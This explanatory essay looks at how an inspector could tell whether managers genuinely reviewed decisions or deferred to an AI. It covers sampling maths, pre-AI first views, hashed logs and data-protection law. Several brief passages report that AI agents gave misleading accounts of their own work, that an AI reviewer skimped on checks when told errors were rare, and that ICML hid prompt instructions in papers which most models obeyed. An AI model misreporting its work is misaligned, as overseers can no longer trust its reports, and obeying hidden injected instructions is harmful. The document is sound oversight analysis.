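If all 50 managers skipped ten files in the same busy week, their workload is a better explanation than 50 failures of character. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Atito, a critic of such checks, who objects that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". This objection has limited force for ICML's reviewers, who had personally promised not to use AI. It is stronger at a company, because the company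 made the promise itself and decides how many files each manager gets.

### How many files to check

Sometimes the inspector only needs to know whether the company broke its promise at all, and for that one delegated decision is enough. The chance of catching at least one in a random sample of *n* files is

*1 − (1 − b·d)^n*

where *b* is the base rate and *d* is the test's detection rate. American food inspectors use the same formula, with a perfect test, in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). The table gives the number of files for a 95% chance of success.

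| Base rate | Perfect test | Test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The total number of files hardly matters as long as it is large. For a population of 10,000 and a rate of 1%, GOV.SI's *Statisticna tabela*, an official Slovenian table for animal disease, gives a sample of 294 instead of 299. The total matters more for the company with 200 decisions. At a 1% base rate, two of them are delegated, and the inspector has to check 155 files for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the test catches only half of the delegated decisions it examines, checking all 200 files finds at least one 75% of the time.

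These sample sizes assume that the test never flags a genuine decision. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal-health service APHIS, makes the same assumption and therefore calls for follow-up tests before anyone acts on a positive result. If all 299 decisions were genuine, the fast-approval test would still flag about 30. The inspector would have to follow up each one, for example by checking print logs and calendars and questioning the manager, before saying the company had broken its promise.

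A sample in which no errors are found can also mislead. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that showing an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* audits with no errors, or 300 for a rate of 1%. It warns that related cases don't count as separate audits. If all 300 files come from three managers, they are weak evidence about the other 47. A weak test may also find nothing even when there are many errors, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out about an automated checker that missed most failures.

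### Where the percentages would come from

No published collection of business approvals seems to identify which decisions managers left to an AI, so nobody can say whether the 60% and the 10% in the example are realistic. Approval logs alone can't identify those decisions. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology startup, describes an engineer who had AI agents read new code, then checked their findings before deciding whether to approve it. The platform recorded only the approval, as it would have if the engineer had checked nothing.

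A company could measure how often each sign, and each pair of signs, appears in decisions whose origin it knows. Files from before it had AI show how often honest managers decide quickly, although some managers even then may have signed a colleague's advice without reading it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. Decisions made this way are known to involve human judgment, so the company can count the signs in those too.

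The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires decisions that managers are known not to have reviewed. The company could ask some managers to sign dummy files without reading them, or use files in which managers missed an obvious planted error. Neither group is quite typical of unreviewed decisions. For example, a manager who is asked to sign without reading has no reason to leave the file open for a while first to make it look reviewed.

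Small trials estimate these rates imprecisely. Suppose 30 of 50 known delegated decisions were fast, as were 20 of 200 known genuine ones. These results match the example's 60% and 10%, but the true rates could plausibly be 45% to 74% for delegated decisions and 6% to 15% for genuine ones. At a 5% base rate, the share of flags that are correct could then be between about 14% and 38%.

The base rate will also change over time. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages*, an AI model acted as the reviewer of another system's drafts. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, when the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review. People may react differently, but managers at a company that advertises its AI as 99% accurate will probably check less. The approval fatigue that Mitchell and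 colleagues describe would also make delegation more common after months of routine approvals than at the start.

The inspector can also bias the count, for instance by treating borderline times as "too fast" only for managers already under suspicion. Green and colleagues recommend keeping experts unaware of facts irrelevant to their task. The inspector should therefore set the time limit in advance and have someone apply it to files with the names removed.

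### When managers know the signs

The example assumes that managers don't know what the inspector counts. Once they know, those who skip the reading can wait before they click. If fast approvals fall from 60% to 30% of delegated decisions, the inspector gets 150 true flags and the same 950 false ones, so only 14% of flags are right. If they fall to 5%, there are 25 true flags, and fewer than 3% of flags are right. That is below the 5% base rate, so a fast approval is then evidence of genuine review. Most of the people who still approve quickly are experts with nothing to hide. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

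ICML's test had the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues report that most AI models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in trials. But the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who knew of it could easily get round it. The researchers think the test may have caught only the most careless cases, so the 795 flagged reviews are a minimum.

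An inspector should start with files that managers signed before they knew about a test, because the test is still as useful on those. If approvals used to take anywhere from one minute to an hour and now cluster just above ten minutes, managers have probably learned of a ten-minute limit. Honest managers may be waiting too, so the cluster is stronger evidence that approval time is no longer a useful sign than that any particular manager is cheating.

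### What to do at 30%, 60% and 95%

How much proof an inspector needs depends on the consequences of the finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) explains that American law requires more proof for more serious intrusions. An officer may pat down a suspect's clothing on reasonable suspicion, but a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) asked 124 judges to express such standards as percentages. On average they put reasonable suspicion at 42%, the ordinary civil standard at 54% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90%, though they disagreed widely about reasonable suspicion.

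At 30%, the inspector has good reason to ask questions, such as whether the manager read the file on paper or discussed it in a meeting. Seven in ten of these inquiries will concern a decision that a person made, so they should take little effort and accuse no one. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the organisers of another AI conference, ICLR, likewise refused to base decisions about peer reviews on detector flags alone and asked for further evidence, such as false claims in the review.

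At 60%, delegation is more likely than not, so the inspector can reasonably ask the company to prove otherwise or to have a second manager decide the case afresh. A fresh decision costs little if the company hasn't spent any money yet, and much more if the warehouse is half built. Disciplining the manager on this evidence would be unfair, since four in ten managers in her position did their job.

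When the probability reaches 95%, the inspector can record a finding that the AI made the decision. About one in 20 such findings will be wrong, so a manager should be able to respond to the finding before her name appears in a report. The inspector should redo the calculation with a lower base rate and with overlapping signs. In the table above, two independent signs give 97% at a base rate of 50%, but the same two signs give 31% if managers delegate 5% of decisions and the experts among them are both quick and unlikely to open attachments.

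## What records would an inspector need?

Fast approvals and unopened attachments rarely make an inspector close to 95% confident, because nobody designed those logs to show who made a decision. A company could keep records that are designed to show this. The most informative would be the manager's own view of a project, written before she sees the AI's recommendation, because it shows what she would have decided without the AI. It also takes the most work to produce. Mitchell and colleagues include it, along with several records that are easier to keep, in an inventory of ways to keep reviewers attentive.

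### The manager's view before the AI's

The software shows the manager the proposal and its attachments but hides the AI's assessment. She enters "fund" or "reject", a few sentences of reasons, and how sure she is. The software saves this entry with the time, then shows her the assessment. She can still change her mind, and the software saves her final decision separately.

With this record, the inspector can interpret agreement. If she wrote "fund" before she saw that the AI recommended funding, she agreed with it without following it. If she wrote "reject" and approved the project ten minutes after reading the assessment, the AI changed the outcome, though perhaps by pointing out something she had missed. When the decision is an amount of money, the inspector can calculate how far she moved:

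*shift towards the AI = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (AI's figure − first figure)*

If a manager would have given $10 million, saw the AI recommend $14 million and approved $12 million, the shift is 0.5, because the manager moved half of the way to the AI's figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that experts had an average shift of 0.51 and that time pressure increased the AI's influence.

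A manager may reasonably move toward the AI's answer, especially if she was unsure of her own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident 36%. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, an inspector should pay most attention to files in which the manager was sure of her view and then dropped it without explaining why.

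### Does writing a view first change the decision?

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave advice, which was wrong in the last case. Half the participants judged each case before they saw the advice, and half afterwards. In the last case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first.

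The people who had judged first then saw the advice and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of their final verdicts were right, compared with 34% when the other group did the same, a difference that chance could explain. So writing down a view first did not reliably protect people from the AI's mistake.

It did leave a record of the AI's influence. In the group that judged first, 49 of the 74 people were right on their own and 32 were right at the end, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer. Of the 42 who were not right at the end, only ten endorsed the AI's answer, and the other 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. An agreement rate would have counted the ten and missed everyone who had moved to "medium".

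*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-ray images. Eight of them made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags, and they reported 65% of the findings the AI had flagged. The 11 who saw the flags immediately reported 71%. Overall accuracy was similar, and making a provisional diagnosis first did not slow the work. After seeing the flags, the eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although they had disagreed with the AI far more often than that.

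Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They did best when they predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. The evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's output improves the final decision is therefore mixed. Judging first may do slight harm when the AI is right. On the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, those who saw correct flags immediately were 96% accurate, and those who diagnosed first were 94% accurate. When the flags were wrong, the two groups were 62% and 66% accurate, respectively. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

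A record of the manager's view before she sees the AI's assessment helps an inspector whatever it shows, but it takes time to produce because she must read the file without the AI's summary. At a little over three hours each, 200 files take about 640 hours, or 80 working days. The company could instead hide the assessment for a random one in five, which would take 16 days. Suppose her first view differs from the AI's in five of those 40 files, but she overrides the AI in only 1% of the files where she sees its assessment first. She is then probably following the AI in many cases where she would have decided differently by herself. Because the sample is small, though, her true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 4% to 27%.

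A manager can also cheat by giving the file to a chatbot on her own phone and copying its answer. If she does this regularly, her first views may match the company's AI more closely than two managers working independently match each other, and the company can measure that.

### Prompts, AI outputs and edits

A company can preserve evidence like the spreadsheet of ChatGPT answers in the NEH case by automatically saving every prompt, AI output and later draft under the project's number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls the full version of this "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from the source data through the AI's recommendation to the decision and its effects.

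With these records, an inspector hardly needs an AI-text detector. If the manager's prompt was "Write a page rejecting this, I don't trust the contractor", the main reason was hers. If she asked only for "a rationale", the AI probably supplied the reasons. Discarded outputs are also useful. If she reran the assessment four times until it recommended funding, she had apparently made up her own mind. Her edits are evidence of thought if they change the substance, for example by reducing the budget or adding a condition, rather than just the wording.

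The company should also save the raw log of what the AI did, because comparing it with the AI's summary can expose a misleading account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave such accounts of their own work.

Storing the text of 200 projects costs very little. The company may worry more that saved prompts will end up in court, as the NEH emails did. Managers who know the company keeps every prompt may also stop asking the AI naive questions, which are often part of checking a proposal properly. The archive also won't include anything they type into a private chatbot.

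### Access logs and requests for information

An ordinary access log is easier to interpret if the inspector compares a manager's reviews with one another. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether her review times fall while her approval rate stays the same, and whether she takes longer over more complex work. If she spent 40 minutes on a typical file in January and four minutes in October, and the files were no shorter, printing them could explain the drop only if she started doing so between those months.

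They also propose recording whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The idea is new and has no experiment behind it, but an inspector could check such requests with the person who received them. If the manager asked an engineer about the drainage on page 60, the engineer also has the question and can say what the manager did with the answer.

### Reasons for agreeing

Polish job-centre clerks had to give reasons only if they departed from the computer's advice. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues that imitated the software in Catalan prisons, confirming the AI's assessment took one click and changing it took more. Arrangements like these make it easier to agree than to disagree, and they leave an inspector without reasons for the decisions she doubts, those in which staff followed the software.

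Requiring reasons in both cases fixes this, but managers will soon fill a box labelled "Why do you agree?" with stock phrases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more pointed questions, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A manager might answer that the warehouse makes sense only if the new port opens by 2028. An inspector can check whether the file supports this claim and whether the AI's assessment already mentioned it. An AI could also write the answer, so the inspector should read it alongside the saved prompts. At ten minutes a project, the answers would take the manager about 33 hours a year. If the company also runs seeded tests, it should keep the dated results with these records.

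However, none of these records shows whether a refusal would have taken effect. To find out, the inspector needs to know what happened to the projects that managers rejected and what authority the company gave those managers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and under what conditions. Its radiology example includes the time available for reviewing the AI's output and how front-line doctors can reach senior colleagues. A written role description can be wrong, so the history of rejected projects is better evidence.

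### How to show that nobody changed a record

The company holds all these records and could alter them before an inspection. Gubrud and Altmann addressed the same problem in their 2013 proposal for inspecting records of attacks, under which armed forces would cryptographically seal the record of each operator's commands. A military could then keep the record secret and still show, if someone later questioned an attack, that it had not edited the record.

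A common way to seal a record is with a *cryptographic hash*, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 in the widely used SHA-256). The same file always produces the same string. Changing "$14 million" to "$17 million" in a file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the original string.

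On the day of each approval, the company calculates the string for that project's records and sends it to the inspector, without the records themselves. A year later, the inspector asks for the records and repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the records haven't changed since the inspector received the string. The inspector holds one string for each of the 200 projects, so the company also can't lose a sealed record without the inspector noticing.

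The company has to send the string outside promptly. If the string stays beside the log, anyone who changes the log can calculate a new string to match, and a string sent in December can't prove that a record existed in March. The company also needs to add random characters to very short records before calculating their strings. Otherwise an outsider could calculate the strings for "approve" and "reject" and see which matches. These calculations take almost no computing power.

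A hash depends only on the characters in a file, so it can't show that a record was true when someone made it. If the manager typed "I have read the whole engineering study" without opening it, a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed her sentence since. The letters that DOGE staff sent in McDonald's name would also have passed the test. A hash also can't reveal a conversation that nobody recorded.

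### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require some logging by systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. The company's AI probably falls outside this class because it assesses warehouses and ports.

None of the high-risk duties applied in December 2026, because an amending law had postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that this law entered into force on 27 July. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new start date at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026,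 reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by that month.

| Duty | Who has it | Applied in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Developers and organisations that use AI | Yes |
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Developers | No |
| Design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (Article 14) | Developers | No |
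| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Both, for logs they control | No |
| Give oversight to people with competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Organisations that use the system | No |
| Tell workers before using the system at their workplace (Article 26) | Employers | No |

Of these duties, only the duty to support learning applies beyond high-risk systems, and under the amendment that duty does not require any particular level of knowledge. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the oversight rules in Article 14. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

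Even after 2027, the compulsory logs may not show who decided. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists the logs' purposes as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the times of use and the names of the people who verified a match, but need not record how they verified it. The Act does not expressly require a log of whether a reviewer opened a file. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for an annual inspection, since by December a company could have deleted the logs from March.

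Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* also notes that a regulator may ask a company months later to prove that nobody modified its log. The company could prove this with a hash of the log that it sent to an outside party when the log was recorded.

### Surveillance, slower work and records written for the inspector

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to judge their performance. A manager may reasonably object to a log of every page she looks at, particularly if the company could use it to fire her.

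Sealing the logs can reduce the intrusion. The company could encrypt each project's log, seal it separately and leave the key with a staff representative. The inspector would pick 20 projects at random, and nobody would read the other 180 logs. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving people who miss a planted error a break, a change of task or retraining. Managers would then have less to fear from the tests, though they would still have to trust the company not to change its policy after a bad year.

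The objection that records slow people down is partly an objection to the time spent reading the files, which accounts for most of the 640 hours. A company that promised human decisions on projects over $10 million has already committed itself to much of that reading. Writing the records takes far less time. Even ten minutes of writing would be a waste for a $300 purchase, so a company should reserve the full set of records for decisions that matter. It should also expect complaints, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

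Managers may also start to tailor their records to the inspector. They might enter a cautious first view that fits any outcome, change a few words in every AI draft, or ask a routine question about each large project. The company can limit this by preferring records that are hard to fake without doing the work. For example, a manager would find it hard to give a sound reason for rejecting a project before seeing the AI's assessment, unless another AI supplied the reason. A company that relies on first views therefore has to keep private chatbots away from its project files, though a manager working from home can easily get round this with a phone.

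## Where should the line between a human decision and an AI decision fall?

People can disagree about whether a human or an AI made a decision even when the records are complete. Suppose the records show that the manager read the AI's assessment of a warehouse for ten minutes, opened nothing else and approved the project. The company and the inspector could accept these facts and still disagree about whether a human made the decision, because they draw the line in different places.

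Data protection law has the most developed lines between human and AI decisions, because European and British law have long treated decisions that a computer makes alone differently from those a person makes.

### The UK regulator's five criteria

Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision about a person as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", though organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as a score that predicts someone's behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tried to fill the gap in draft guidance of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM is automated decision-making.) The person involved should:

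1. review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These requirements apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. Someone has to review each decision before it takes effect, and designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

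Most of the list concerns the power to refuse and the competence to use it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the ICO now puts more emphasis on competence than before. So a manager who reads everything but can't follow the engineering study would probably fail.

The ICO's first criterion apparently requires a review that could change the outcome, even if it doesn't. The full wording is ambiguous because it calls for a review "to ensure actual impact on the outcome", which, taken literally, would exclude a reviewer who agrees with the system. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as often late, and a personnel manager looks at the data and then issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager did what the flag suggested.

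The criteria could still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), expected later in the year.

### Two kinds of decision in one hiring process

The ICO also examined how employers use automated tools to recruit staff. It spoke with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the candidates' scores and chose who advanced.

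The ICO disagrees in *Meaningful human involvement*. It often saw evidence that managers studied high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring ones. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager's training says to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. Candidates whose answers the manager weighed got a human decision, even though they went through the same process.

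An inspector needs to classify each decision separately, because one process can include both human and AI decisions. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and an AI tool marks 50 green, 100 amber and 350 red. If the hiring manager studies the greens and half of the ambers and rejects everyone else unread, a human decided about only 100 of the 500. Everyone she hires has had a real review, so an inspector who looks only at the files of successful candidates would miss the 400 unread rejections.

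The ICO's findings on human involvement don't include how many employers did this or how many candidates it affected, so they are more a regulator's judgment from interviews and documents than a measurement. They still cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, the ICO cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. It suggests that the figures are low because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers in its recruitment study would also have said that their systems kept some human involvement.

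### Uber's drivers and Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Four Uber drivers tested this requirement in Amsterdam after the company permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

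Uber's software applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand, and that internal protocols required staff to consider facts besides the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that two employees had to agree unanimously before Uber closed an account. The lower court accepted in 2021 that humans had been involved.

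The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's view that Uber had not shown the staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because he did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible.

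The judges found only that Uber had not shown what the Kraków staff did, not that the staff had failed to read the files. Two employees could study a driver's trips carefully for an hour without phoning him, and a five-minute call might be a formality. An interview is still useful evidence because the driver can contradict a false account of it, whereas only Uber knows what happened in Kraków.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The ruling followed complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found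 that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Even if the fine is upheld, it will give inspectors little help in identifying human reviewers who rubber-stamp AI decisions, because it punishes decisions in which, according to the regulator, no human took part. The regulator's 2025 draft guidance is more relevant. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the draft calls for reviewers who have genuine authority to overrule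 the algorithm and do so when warranted.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulations take effect for automated decisions on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they set three conditions for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

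California expects less technical knowledge than the ICO does, since reviewers must understand the system's output but not its logic. It is more explicit that they should look beyond the output. If the engineering study contains relevant facts that the AI's assessment leaves out, a manager who read only the assessment would seem not to meet California's standard. She might meet the standard in the ICO's draft if the assessment gave her the data and factors behind the recommendation.

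### Four places to draw the line

These rules combine several ideas about what makes a decision human, and the ideas are easier to judge separately.

One possible line is the *power to refuse*. In ordinary organisations, a person has authority over a matter if she can say no to it, whether or not she does. Nobody concludes that a chief executive has lost control because she let her divisions' proposals through. An inspector can also check for this power fairly easily, from role descriptions and from what happened to the projects that managers rejected. But under this test, decisions would still count as human even if every manager stopped reading the proposals. The company could leave every choice to the AI and still pass, as long as a competent person had a working "reject" button. She might not stay competent for long, either, if the skills needed for checking fade with disuse, as Mitchell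 and colleagues report.

*Actual consideration* is closer to what most people would understand by a promise that humans will decide. Australian judges required something similar of ministers when they called for an "active intellectual process". But an inspector can't observe consideration. It also comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much thought a $14 million warehouse deserves, and requiring three hours a file would be expensive. Consideration also isn't enough by itself, because a manager can think hard about a project that head office will fund whatever she concludes.

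The argument for using *effect on the outcome* as the test is that a company can't pass it just by holding meetings and filling in forms. If the results always match the AI's recommendations, the humans have added nothing. The EU's highest court came close to this approach in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Rijo explains that, under the ruling, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord using it "draws strongly" on it. So the score can count as the decision even when a bank employee formally grants or refuses the loan.

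However, this line gives a good reviewer less credit as the AI improves. Suppose the AI gets 10% of its 200 recommendations wrong. A reviewer who catches every error changes 20 outcomes. If a better AI gets 1% wrong, she changes only two, even though she does the same work.

Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the promise. If the purpose was to have a person weigh each project, she has fully kept it. If it was to keep people in control of where money goes, her shrinking effect is a reason to worry, however careful she is. Kulveit and colleagues would have grounds to worry about an economy where many reviewers worked diligently but never changed a decision.

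The last candidate is a *presumption of delegation*, under which the inspector treats a decision as the AI's unless the records prove that a person reviewed it. This settles cases where evidence is missing, but it still needs one of the other lines to define what the records have to prove.

### Who should have to prove it

Canadian courts presume that a visa officer considered all the evidence, and in Australia Carrascalao had to prove that the minister had not. The Amsterdam court in effect expected Uber to show what its staff had done. A slide from a Dutch law lecture on Zwenneblog (2023) raises the question of whether the ruling partly reversed the burden of proof.

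The best reason for putting the burden of proof on the organisation is that it knows what its staff did and can easily record it. A driver in London can't find out what happened in Kraków. If the inspector has to prove that a company delegated a decision to an AI, the company also gains from keeping bad records, because they leave less evidence.

But many genuine reviews leave no proof. In the example of the 50 managers who made 10,000 decisions and left 500 of them to the AI, suppose (the percentages are again illustrative) that the records prove review for 90% of the 9,500 genuine decisions and misleadingly seem to prove it for 20% of the delegated ones. The presumption then classes 1,350 decisions as delegated, though people really made 950 of them, or 70%. If better record-keeping documents 99% of the genuine decisions, the total falls to 495, of which people made 19%. So a presumption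 can be tolerable where the company has kept good records from the start, but it is unfair where nobody told the managers what to keep.

It can also wrongly favor a manager who has a chatbot fill in the answer to "What assumption does this approval rest on?" over one who thinks about the project but writes nothing down.

A narrower rule avoids some of this. The parties could agree in advance which records the company must keep for its largest projects, and apply the presumption only to those projects. For the rest, the company would have to answer only after the inspector found a sign of delegation, such as an impossibly short approval time. If the company has no answer, the inspector can record that it failed to show human review, without finding that the AI decided. An inspector may not have to rule for one side, as the court in Amsterdam did.

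### The same hard cases under each line

The four lines agree about a doctor who rejects 50 insurance claims in ten seconds without seeing a file, except that he may have had the power to refuse. They differ more over cases like these:

| What the manager does | Power to refuse | Actual consideration | Effect on the outcome | Presumption of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of three sites that the AI shortlisted from 40 | Human, if she can reject all three | Human for the choice among three, AI for dropping the other 37 | Shared, with more from the AI | AI for the shortlist, unless records show that someone reviewed it |
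| Reads only the AI's summary | Human, if the summary tells her enough to object | Human, if the summary is complete and accurate | AI, unless she departs from it | AI, unless someone checked the summary |
| Sets a rule that the AI applies | Human for the rule; AI for each case, unless someone can stop it | Human for the rule, AI for any judgment it leaves open | Human, if the rule leaves little open | Human, if the saved rule reproduces the results |
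| Agrees, after careful thought, with an AI that is nearly always right | Human | Human | AI in nearly every case | Human, if she recorded her own view or reasons |

An AI cuts 40 possible sites to a shortlist of three, and a manager picks one. Entropy, the measure Douer and Meyer use, gives a rough idea of how the AI and the manager shared the choice. If all 40 sites were equally likely at first, the choice involved log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, of uncertainty. The AI's shortlist removed 3.7 bits, and the manager's pick removed the other 1.6. By this measure, the AI did about 70% of the narrowing and the manager 30%. The AI's share may be larger if it listed one good site beside two poor ones.

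It matters which decision the company promised a human would make. If it promised that a human would choose the site, the manager made a real choice, though from a shortlist she didn't draw up. She should at least be able to see the other 37 sites and ask for one to be put back on the list. If the AI discards 140 of 200 funding proposals before any manager sees them, it has rejected each of those proposals, much like the red candidates in the ICO's case study. This is true even if a manager then chooses carefully among the remaining 60.

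As with the Australian ministers, much depends on whether the summary given to the manager is complete. If it leaves out the flood risk, she still has a working button but can't refuse on that ground.

The ICO distinguishes a simple rule that a person sets from an evaluation that the system makes. A business that decides which payment cards to accept has made the decision, and the system only applies it. A lettings platform makes the decision itself when it uses someone's rental history and behaviour to work out whether to let them a house. By the same reasoning, "reject any proposal without an environmental permit" is the manager's decision every time the AI applies it, whereas "fund projects with a strong strategic fit" leaves nearly all of the decision to the AI.

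Most rules are somewhere between the two, but the company can test them. It could have two employees and a different AI system separately apply the rule to 30 old files. If they nearly always reach the same result, the rule determines the result, and the person who wrote it made the decision. Fox's question to ChatGPT, whether a grant related "at all to DEI", would probably have failed this test, because ChatGPT answered "yes" for grants in which NEH staff had seen no connection.

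Even a precise rule can give the wrong result in an unusual case, as Cigna's list of accepted tests did with van Terheyden's blood test. A manager who sets a rule keeps more control if someone reviews the cases it fits poorly before the decision takes effect.

In the case of careful agreement, only the effect line counts the decision as the AI's, and for a single project that seems wrong. The manager understood the proposal, could have stopped it and chose not to. If agreeing made the decision the AI's, she could make it her own only by rejecting a good project.

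The best test for a promise about particular decisions is genuine review, which requires that the manager had the power to refuse and actually considered the decision. How often review changes the outcome is more useful as a yearly figure. If that figure falls towards zero, the company should find out whether the AI got better or the managers stopped checking.

### Is data protection law the right model?

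The rules about automated decisions exist to protect the people those decisions affect. An agreement to keep authority with humans may have a different purpose, and if it does, several features of the law don't suit it.

The most basic limit of Article 22 is its scope, which covers only decisions about individuals that affect them significantly. Funding a $14 million warehouse is not a decision about an individual, so the company could let its AI fund every project without breaching Article 22. The UK's rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), are even narrower because they count a decision as significant only if it affects the person adversely. That makes sense for someone who fears a wrongful refusal, but in an agreement about who controls the company's money, approvals matter at least as much.

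The law also leaves out much of the influence an AI can have. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, points out that a person often takes the final decision while an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so people affected by these partly automated ones may never learn how the algorithm worked. Metikoš prefers the broader Austrian reading, under which they could ask for an explanation.

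The ICO tells employers that they can choose between meaningful human involvement and full automation with safeguards. Under the GDPR, where a contract or the person's consent permits an automated decision, the safeguards include the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. This can work for a rejected job applicant, who knows about the rejection and has a reason to complain. But when an AI funds a mediocre warehouse, the applicant has no reason to appeal. If a human reviews such decisions only after a complaint, the AI will in practice make them.

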